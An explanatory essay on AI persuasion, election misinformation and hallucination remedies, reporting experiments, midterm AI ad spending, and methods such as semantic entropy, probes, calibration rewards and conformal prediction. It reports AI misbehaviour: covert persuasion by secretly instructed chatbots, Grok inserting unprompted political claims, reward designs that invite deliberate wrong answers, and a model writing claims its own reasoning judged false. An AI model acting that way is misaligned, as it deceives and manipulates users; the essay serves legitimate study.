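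Better-quality misinformation would not change much either, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*. Most people see very little misinformation, and most of what exists works without being realistic. Its producers may prefer a rough look because it seems more authentic. Tailoring messages to individuals would also change little, because generative AI hardly affects the systems that decide who sees a message, and most recipients don't pay attention to it anyway.

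The Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 fits this argument well. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The high cost of writing, which Marcus had stressed, does not seem to have held the campaign back.

Schroeder and colleagues, Marcus included, argue that the same figures reflect the limits of human labour. Paid staff are expensive, work at a human pace and can try only a few versions of a message, whereas a swarm could test enormous numbers of variants and keep the ones that work. The Russian operation also aimed to spread distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout would miss. This reasonably explains the number of attempts, but it explains reach less fully, because an agent still needs followers, or a recommendation algorithm that favours its posts, before anybody reads them. It is not yet known whether agents can win an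 audience among the other 99%.

### How far a chatbot can move opinion

Besides fake posts, AI can be used for persuasion through chatbots, which can argue with one person at a time and answer their objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested this on 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

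The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message the same model had written. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points on average, which supports Simon, Altay and Mercier on that point. The most effective instruction, to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible.

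Many of those facts were wrong. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was only 62% when it was told to focus on information, compared with 78% under other instructions, possibly because a model told to supply more facts soon runs out of those it can produce reliably.

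| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (points out of 100) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

The last row follows from the two above it. A person in the most persuasive conversations would therefore have heard roughly seven times as many false claims.

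The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one condition, a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than when told to use real facts. This test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion, and after accounting for that number, the researchers found no extra advantage from inaccurate claims. An honest persuader with enough true facts might do just as well. However, a developer who trains a model only to persuade has no reason to check whether its facts are true.

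Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. They used a second model to choose, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations, so the gain relied on substantial resources beyond the small model.

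### Against debaters and canvassers

In experiments published in 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win a £1,000 prize. Each persuader held typed conversations with members of the British public.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
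|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

No individual debater or member of the public did better than the AI's average. The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters typed 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage may therefore be smaller in a spoken debate, where nobody can deliver a long reply almost at once.

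Participants were bad at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This is good evidence for Marcus's point that people do not catch the errors, at least in a quick exchange where they have little chance to look anything up.

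The AI was also better than human canvassers at changing behaviour. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

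The changes in opinion also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A lasting shift of nearly two points from a quarter of an hour of typing is still remarkable, but a campaign that wanted the full effect on polling day would have to hold the conversation shortly beforehand or repeat it.

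### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these experiments paid people to discuss politics with a persuader. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and its owner has secretly told it to influence them. The concern followed a real case in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

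The researchers built a chatbot service with web search and other familiar features, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally and at most once in a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

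| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Plausible range for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Median words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect on attitudes was barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point shift in support could easily be due to chance. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to hear about basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story and suggested topics to every group's home page, but by the end 40% of the covert group had still heard nothing about basic income.

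The rarity of covert arguments explains only part of the difference. Among people who received one because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is a much weaker argument than a whole conversation on the subject.

Timing probably matters as well. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while the effects of many covert remarks had weeks to fade. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before measurement, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as causal, because people's own behaviour determined who was in that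 group. Still, comparing 1 point with 21 exaggerates how much more persuasive an open conversation would be by the time of a vote.

People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. An owner who told a chatbot to argue harder would presumably lose more customers and be more likely to be found out.

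The experiment made persuasion easier than it would normally be, because the researchers picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid participants to use the chatbot often. But the researchers also instructed the chatbot to be discreet and did not train it specially to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study, all of which made persuasion harder. A company that subtly slanted its chatbot's answers on every political subject would have many more chances to influence people than the researchers did, but it would also leave much more evidence for outsiders to find.

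### Talking people out of false beliefs

The same persuasive ability can correct falsehoods. In the best-known experiments, published by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in *Science* in 2024, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it using facts. Their belief weakened, and the effect was still present two months later. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials of such conversations, which reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Velez and colleagues' own open conversation about basic income had a somewhat smaller effect, even though many people expect conspiracy beliefs to be unusually hard to change.

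A later experiment by Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that the conversations also work when participants think they are talking to a person. This suggests that the arguments persuade participants, who are not simply deferring to a machine. It also means that an "AI" label may do little to protect people from bad arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although Velez and colleagues cite other work in which people found a model less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased.

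Other experiments, however, have used chatbots to persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. A model that produces many plausible claims can argue for or against a conspiracy theory, depending on its owner's instructions. The trials with conspiracy believers also share a limitation with the other persuasion experiments, because participants had agreed to discuss the theory for several minutes, which someone who has just seen an exciting rumour may not want to do.

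On social media, users now summon chatbots into public political arguments, where everyone following can read the reply. A correction can therefore reach people who would never have asked for one, but so can an error. The audits of chatbots found both corrections and errors. The riskiest claims were new ones with little reliable coverage, which are often the ones people argue about. Grok's behaviour in May 2025 is a further warning about relying on one company's chatbot to settle public disputes.

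### Elections from 2024 to the US midterms of 2026

Before the 2024 elections, Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* described one camp that expected a deluge of AI misinformation and another that expected more misinformation but little effect. Events were closer to the second prediction. In New Hampshire, up to 20,000 voters received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting, and Donald Trump circulated an AI image of Taylor Swift endorsing him. But the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

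*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the evidence from 2024 and concluded that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) agreed that the catastrophe some people feared had not happened, but warned against mistaking this for stability. The November 2026 midterms were a better test because campaigns were using AI heavily by then.

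The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count of American political ads generated or enhanced with AI.

| Date of report | Ads found | Spending | Disclosed the use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | |
| Mid-October | 220 | at least $137 million | under 30% |

The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the October totals, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the videos carried no disclosure. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the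 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a final figure from the fact-checking organisation Poynter that was more than 3,000 times the amount for 2024. That ratio sounds alarming mainly because the 2024 amount was tiny, at most about $62,000.

All these totals are probably too low. The Wesleyan researchers found ads through news reports and searches for AI disclaimers, and by looking for AI images in ads they already tracked, so they will have missed unlabelled ads that looked ordinary. For the same reason, the true share of AI ads without a label is probably higher than 70%. Many advertisers had no duty to disclose their use of AI, because the federal government and many states do not require it. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the "patchwork" of state laws.

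An ad made with AI isn't necessarily deceptive, since a campaign may use AI for a background scene that it would otherwise have bought from a picture library. Some AI ads, though, were plainly fabrications. PolitiFact describes six ads from a group called Citizens for Sanity that mocked James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. One shows an invented scene in which a lifelike Talarico talks about reckoning with his "whiteness" while a woman hurries her children past him.

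Advertisers paid $187 million to put these ads in front of people, which is evidence against Marcus's emphasis on cheap production. Getting people's attention is still expensive, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect. But a well-funded campaign can buy that attention, and cheap production lets it make many more ads.

Counts of ads and dollars do not show whether anybody changed their vote. The best guide is research on ordinary political advertising. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of 59 randomised experiments which found that campaign ads have small effects on how voters see candidates, whatever the message and whoever sends it. AI was also considerably more persuasive in conversation than in one-way messages such as ads. AI-made ads as a whole therefore probably changed few votes. A fabricated scene could be an exception because viewers may take it for evidence about the candidate.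 Because 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, the other side's ads would have done little to cancel any effect they had.

Few people seem to have turned to chatbots for political advice. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation, according to company data that Velez and colleagues cite. A small share of a very large number of conversations can still include many voters, and users of other chatbots may behave differently.

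### Why experiments and election studies disagree

An experiment can find that a chatbot moves opinion by 21 points while a study of a real election finds nothing, and both can be right. The effect on an electorate is roughly

$r \cdot a \cdot d$

where $r$ is the share of voters who have a persuasive conversation, $a$ is the immediate effect on them, and $d$ is the share of that effect that remains on election day. Persuasion experiments set $r$ to 100%, because everyone in the group has the conversation, and usually measure opinion before any of the effect can fade.

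Suppose the immediate effect is the 21 points that Velez and colleagues found. About 40% of the effect remained after a month in the 2025 experiments, and 14% after five to ten months in the 2026 ones. Combining these figures gives rough estimates of 8 points after a month and 3 points after five to ten months.

| Voters who have the conversation | Shift if it is a month before the vote | Shift if it is five to ten months before |
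|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 points | 0.03 points |
| 5% | 0.4 points | 0.15 points |
| 50% | 4.2 points | 1.5 points |

These figures are probably too high for a national election, because most voters hold firmer views on candidates than on basic income and hear arguments from both sides. Even so, the effect depends heavily on how many voters chatbots reach. At 5% of voters, it would matter only in a close race, but at 50% it could decide many elections. The experiments are therefore a warning about what could happen if people routinely discussed politics with chatbots, but they are a poor estimate of what has happened so far.

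Election studies can't measure AI's effect directly, because nobody can observe the same election without AI. Researchers can look for fakes, count how many people saw them and compare the election result with the polls, but polls often miss by several points, so this comparison wouldn't detect a shift of 0.4 points. A finding of "no significant evidence" that AI altered a result is good grounds for rejecting predictions of a catastrophe, but it doesn't rule out an effect large enough to decide a close race. It also doesn't cover harms that don't show up in the result, such as a candidate withdrawing after months of harassment.

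Field experiments like the one by Velez and colleagues avoid both problems because they have a comparison group and let people behave fairly naturally. But although more than 2,500 people completed the final survey, the estimate of the covert effect on support for basic income was uncertain by almost three points in either direction. Reducing that uncertainty to half a point would take about thirty times as many people.

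### What damage to public debate would look like

Showing that AI has damaged public debate would require evidence about whole populations over time. One useful measure is how well people tell true stories from false ones. Suppose people now believe 70% of true stories and 30% of false ones (invented numbers). If the share of false stories they believed rose to 50%, they would be deceived more often. If the share of true stories they believed fell to 50% instead, the harm would be the one the liar's dividend predicts, where people stop accepting good evidence. A survey about false stories alone would not detect this second harm.

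Repeated surveys could reveal such a decline in trust but not its cause, since trust in the media and governments was already falling before chatbots existed. To find the cause, a social media company could hide posts by suspected AI accounts from a random sample of users and compare their beliefs with everyone else's weeks later. If swarms create a false impression of consensus, users who no longer see them should change their estimates of what other people think, even if their own opinions stay the same. Researchers would first have to identify the accounts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* suggests looking for accounts that persist, coordinate, adapt and divide up tasks, although well-organised human activists do all of these things too.

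The liar's dividend is easier to test. Researchers could show people a genuine recording of a politician's misconduct, then give some of them a denial that calls it AI-generated and others an ordinary denial. If the AI claim restored more support than the ordinary denial, and its effect grew each year, that would be strong evidence that knowledge of AI fakes is helping politicians escape blame for real misconduct.

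Outsiders could detect covert persuasion by a chatbot without waiting for people's opinions to change. Velez and colleagues point out that such persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so auditors who regularly send it the same questions could notice when its answers begin to lean one way. These audits would work best if they also covered everyday subjects, such as household budgets and job hunting, because the covert chatbot in the experiment made its case while discussing such subjects.

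## Remedies that make models state confidence or decline to answer

A chatbot's wrong answers usually look just like its right ones, which helps explain why people in the trials and persuasion experiments caught so few of them. Some remedies attach a confidence score to each answer so that software can withhold doubtful answers or send them to a person. The score doesn't give the model new knowledge, so reducing wrong answers this way generally means answering fewer questions.

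### Answering only above a threshold

In selective answering, a system gives an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it says "I don't know" or passes the question on. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case, given the penalties for an error and for a rejection. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold can lower the risk, but the system then answers fewer questions, a trade-off that *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls fundamental.

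Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives each answer a confidence score (the figures are invented). Of the 50 answers it scores at 95%, 48 are right. Of the 30 it scores at 75%, 22 are right. Of the 20 it scores at 40%, 8 are right.

| | Answer everything | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Right | 78 | 70 | 48 |
| Wrong | 22 | 10 | 2 |
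| Selective risk | 22% | 12.5% | 4% |
| Points if an error costs 1 | 56 | 60 | 46 |
| Points if an error costs 9 | −120 | −20 | 30 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% prevents 8 wrong answers but gives up 22 right ones. That is worth doing only if a wrong answer does more than 2.75 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is probably true of drug doses and false of pub quizzes. The last two rows use the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, under which a 50% threshold goes with a penalty of 1 point and a 90% threshold with a penalty of 9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) puts the same trade-off in one formula, where $\tau$ is the threshold and $U$ is a rescaled score per question:

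$U = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{risk} - \tau)$

The score is positive only when accuracy on the questions answered exceeds the threshold $\tau$. With $\tau$ at 0.9, answering 80 questions scores 0.8 × (0.875 − 0.9) = −0.02, while answering 50 scores 0.03.

Declining to answer low-confidence questions lowers the error rate only if the confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones, an ability called discrimination that depends on where the score comes from. If 78% of the answers had been right at every level of confidence, answering only 50 of the 100 questions would have left 39 right and 11 wrong, which is still a 22% error rate.

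### Asking the model to rate itself

The simplest method is to show the model the question and its own answer and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. The software can use the number the model writes, or the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the next word when asked whether the answer is correct.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared this kind of self-check with the average likelihood the model had assigned to the words of its answer, which requires no second question. It used small open models from the Qwen family and two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions built around popular misconceptions).

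| | Average likelihood | Self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Science, Qwen-7B: errors when answering 80% of questions | 36.9% | 27.1% |
| Science, Qwen-7B: share it can answer with 10% errors | 0.9% | 46.3% |
| Science, Qwen-1.5B: errors when answering 50% of questions | 46.2% | 32.1% |
| Misconceptions, Qwen-7B: errors when answering 80% of questions | 44.4% | 39.5% |

The second row matters most to an operator. An operator who could tolerate one error in ten could have used Qwen-7B for almost none of the science questions with the old signal, but for nearly half with the self-check.

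The self-check brought a modest gain on the misconceptions. The total likelihood of the answer, which requires no second question, did better, with 37.5% errors. A model that has learned a popular myth from its training text will probably rate it as true when asked to check it. The study warns that a self-check can do harm if it gives wrong answers relatively high confidence.

### Sampling several answers

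A second method asks the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. In the simplest version, Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, a model answered twice and abstained if the answers differed. Comparing the wording doesn't work well, because "It opened in 1932" and "1932" are the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues in 2024, compared meanings instead, a method called semantic entropy.

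*HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. The software samples $K$ answers. A second, smaller model takes each pair and judges whether each answer implies the other, and if so, the two go into the same cluster. The share of answers in cluster $k$ is $p_k$, and the semantic entropy is

$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$

If ten answers all give 1932 as the year a bridge opened, they form one cluster and the entropy is 0. If five give 1932, three give 1934 and two give 1931, the entropy is about 1.03, or 45% of the maximum for ten answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which would have been the maximum entropy for three answers, so the method would easily have caught that hallucination.

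Long answers need an extra step because one answer may contain a dozen claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) samples 25 new responses to the same prompt and records whether each one supports, contradicts or is neutral about the claim being tested. The claim's score is the entropy of the responses across those three categories. The operator has to pay for the 25 extra responses.

The performance of semantic entropy seems to vary a great deal with the questions. Researchers usually measure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones by AUC, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer that the score ranks correctly, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached only 0.60. BEACON's own detector, which combines it with 30 other features, such as whether the answer survives a rewording of the question, reached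 0.82. The true gap may be smaller, because BEACON compares the best run of its own detector with a rival method on its own benchmark. But 0.60 is low enough that nobody should assume semantic entropy works on a new kind of question without testing it there.

### Reading the network's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small program that learns to predict from these numbers whether an answer is false. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes the standard linear version. Researchers collect answers that they have already marked as hallucinated or not, record the hidden state $u$ at one layer and one position, and fit a list of weights $w$ so that

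$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^{\top} u)$

is close to 1 for hallucinated answers and close to 0 for the rest. Here $w^{\top}u$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $u$, and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The probe can use a hidden state from before the model has written anything, which lets the system decline at once, or from after it has processed the answer.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applied probes to each token as the model wrote it, to flag invented names and other specific details. Linear probes had an AUC above 0.85 on long answers, including health answers, and a version that also makes small changes to the model exceeded 0.89. Scores based on the entropy of the model's predictions had AUCs of only about 0.71 to 0.74 on one set of long answers. For three further models, 2,000 labelled examples from each were enough to train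 probes of similar quality.

Even with an AUC near 0.9, the detector makes many mistakes in use. When the researchers set it to wrongly flag 10% of the correct details, it caught about two-thirds of the hallucinated ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a long answer names 100 people, drugs and dates, and 10 of them are invented. The detector would flag about 7 of the invented ones and 9 of the correct ones. A reader could then check 16 items instead of 100 and find most of the errors. Software that deleted everything flagged would remove the 9 correct items along with the 7 invented ones, and would leave 3 invented ones in place.

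Probes take little compute, but they require access to the hidden states, which developers have and most customers of commercial chatbots don't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a tool that turns internal activity into sentences. Anthropic applied it to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. In one recurring pattern, the internal activity indicated that a caveat mattered, but the response left it out. This shows that hidden states can contain warnings that don't reach the reader, though the transcripts were selected and so can't establish how common the pattern is.

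### Training for honest confidence

Developers can also change the model so that the confidence it states is worth more. They often train reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* found that this damages calibration, as one would expect of a reward that never penalises a guess. The alternative in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), called RLCR, has the model state a confidence $q$ along with its answer. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

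$c - (q - c)^2$

A right answer given with full confidence scores 1, a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence scores -1. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the average reward is $2pq - q^2$. This is largest when $q$ equals $p$, so the model does best by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. The average reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

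A different penalty can undo this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence but has no upper limit, so a model may score better by deliberately giving wrong answers and rating its confidence in them near zero. With a 50% chance of being right, an honest attempt would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 under that penalty, while a deliberate error would score 0. Under RLCR, the honest attempt averages 0.25. The logarithmic penalty favours deliberate errors on hard questions, where the chance of being right is below about 65%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a matching pattern in tests, where poorly designed confidence rewards reduced accuracy compared with training for accuracy alone, mostly on the harder questions.

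According to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, RLCR substantially improved calibration on a range of datasets while maintaining accuracy, even on kinds of question not used in training. It also outperformed separate classifiers that score finished answers. A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning. Neither reward trains a model to decline. A guess with a small chance $p$ of success still earns $p^2$, which is never negative, so developers have to add a confidence threshold afterwards.

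The other route is to train the model to abstain by penalizing confident errors but not "I don't know". This makes the model simpler to use, but it is harder to tell whether the training did anything besides make it answer less often. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini on SimpleQA, but it answered only 37% of the questions, and o4-mini might have done as well if it had answered only the 37% it was surest of. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore proposes adjusting the threshold on the ordinary model until it answers as many questions as the trained one, then comparing the two. A threshold is also more practical because an operator can change it in a minute without retraining the model.

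### Conformal prediction

A hospital may want a guarantee about errors as well as a confidence score. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that derives such a guarantee from any confidence score, good or bad. The operator first collects a calibration set, say 99 questions with known answers, and scores how badly each right answer fits the model's output. The 90th of these scores, counting from the best fit, becomes the cut-off. For a new question, the system returns every candidate answer that fits at least as well as the cut-off.

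If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, so the returned set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even with a poor scoring method, though the sets are longer.

Nobody can list every possible free-text answer, so researchers have adapted the method. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one adaptation, by Quach and colleagues, which samples responses until the set is likely to include at least one that is acceptable. That would be a weak guarantee for a patient, because the people in Bean and colleagues' trial were bad at picking the right suggestion out of two or three.

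A guarantee about single answers is more useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate among the calibration answers that would pass a given threshold, calculates an upper bound on the true rate, and keeps the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. Suppose 200 calibration answers pass and 6 are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is nearly 6%, so this threshold fails a target of 5%. Stricter targets require more graded answers. To support a limit of one error in a thousand at the same confidence, an operator would need about 3,000 with no mistakes.

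The guarantee also holds only on average. A system that meets a 5% limit overall may make all its errors on doses for infants, like the first of the two hospital systems described earlier. Setting a separate limit for each group of questions addresses this, but each group then needs enough calibration examples of its own.

Everything above assumes exchangeability, meaning that new questions resemble the calibration set closely enough for their order to make no difference. Without it, a new question is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the proof fails. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested this case by calibrating a filter that removes doubtful claims on text written by GPT-4, then applying it to text from Qwen3-4B. The factuality of what remained could fall below the guaranteed level, especially when that level was high. Some ways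 of scoring claims still seemed to meet the guaranteed level, but the filter then kept much less useful content.

The guarantee also requires the model to stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that running the model differently changes the scores and so breaks the same assumption. A customer who uses a chatbot online may not know when its supplier has done this. For news, the questions keep changing, so a filter calibrated in spring offers no guarantee about a rumour that starts in autumn.

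### Why products still guess

Declining to answer has a commercial cost, and developers' published figures suggest that they take that cost seriously. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, reports that on SimpleQA the August version of GPT-5 answered 46% of questions correctly and hallucinated on 49%, while the October version answered 44% correctly and hallucinated on 52%. If these figures are shares of all the questions, GPT-5 declined only about one question in twenty. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declined far more often, so GPT-5's low rate was probably a choice and not a technical limit.

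Leaderboards that penalise errors can still rank a model highly when it often guesses. AA-Omniscience subtracts only one point for a wrong answer, so a model with wide knowledge can guess often and still score well. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the overall index and on accuracy but 15th on how often a model declines instead of answering wrongly.

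In September 2026 Anthropic reported a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, on the public AA-Omniscience questions. That is 57 more right answers than wrong ones per hundred questions, so at most 21 were wrong. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. The score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. If it subtracted three or nine, Mythos 5 would have scored higher, and a hospital might reasonably prefer that model.

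OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, lists a single test under hallucinations, which measures performance in cases that users flagged. These cases are realistic, but users flag only the errors they notice, and the ones they miss are more dangerous. A buyer can't compare the two companies on this evidence because they report different things.

Developers can fairly object that a model that keeps declining also fails its users. In the invented example, the 90% threshold withholds 30 right answers, and the people who wanted them may turn to a worse source or to none. This is a good reason not to use one strict threshold for every purpose, but a weaker reason to reject selective answering, because a service can set a low threshold for recipes and a high one for drug doses. When the model is unsure, the service can also run a search or refer the question to a pharmacist.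 The trade-off between caution and knowledge has also weakened, as Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience show.

Better calibration wouldn't stop a model from writing something it has already identified as false. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to contradict its own stated beliefs when an operator instructed it to, for example by writing that the moon landing was faked. The model's reasoning identified the claim as false, but it complied anyway, partly because it rated the request as low in harm.

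Errors that a model makes consistently are a more general problem. Semantic entropy depends only on the model's own answers, so if all 25 samples repeat the same falsehood, it scores zero, the same as a well-known fact. *Reliability Scales Inversely* includes a "blindness test" of the method for this reason. A self-check may also repeat the mistake. Probes have a better chance of catching it because they are trained on answers labelled as true or false, but they missed about a third of the invented details while wrongly flagging one in ten correct ones.

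## Remedies that check answers against sources, repeated runs and formal rules

A model's confidence is little help in detecting a falsehood that it repeats every time, so developers also check its answers against documents, other models or sets of rules. These checks work best on questions with formal answers, and less well when software first has to interpret ordinary language.

### Retrieval, step by step

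Retrieval means fetching documents and having the model answer from them. The software turns the user's question into a search query and compares it with an index of passages. Many systems do this by converting each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. If $q$ is the query's list and $d$ a passage's list, the usual score is

$\frac{q \cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$

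which is close to 1 when the lists have nearly the same proportions. The software adds the highest-scoring passages to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them, usually with links.

A passage can score highly because it is on the right subject, even if it is false. A passage stating that a drug is safe in pregnancy and one stating that it is unsafe use nearly the same words, so their scores will be close. The search can also fail to find the right page because the user phrased the question differently, or because nobody has written that page yet. The model then writes from whatever the search finds, so content from planted web pages can get into answers.

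Sometimes the search finds a page that is wrong. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his team asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Because the papers were real, confirming that they existed would not have exposed the problem, and software would have to look them up in a list of retractions.

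Even when a model has the right page, it may misread it or cite it for a claim the page doesn't support. The two audits of Google's AI Overviews found that 11% of claims on trending searches and about 43% of cited statements on health lacked proper support. In HalluHard, many claims also failed even with web search.

Small failure rates add up across steps. Suppose the system finds the right page, the page is accurate, the model reads it correctly and the citation is correct, each 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four steps succeed for only about 81% of claims.

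Searching better sources removes only some of these failures. The legal research tools in the Stanford test by Magesh and colleagues retrieved real documents but still hallucinated. That test is too old to describe current products. More recent court records show that products sold to lawyers still produce errors, but they don't show how often.

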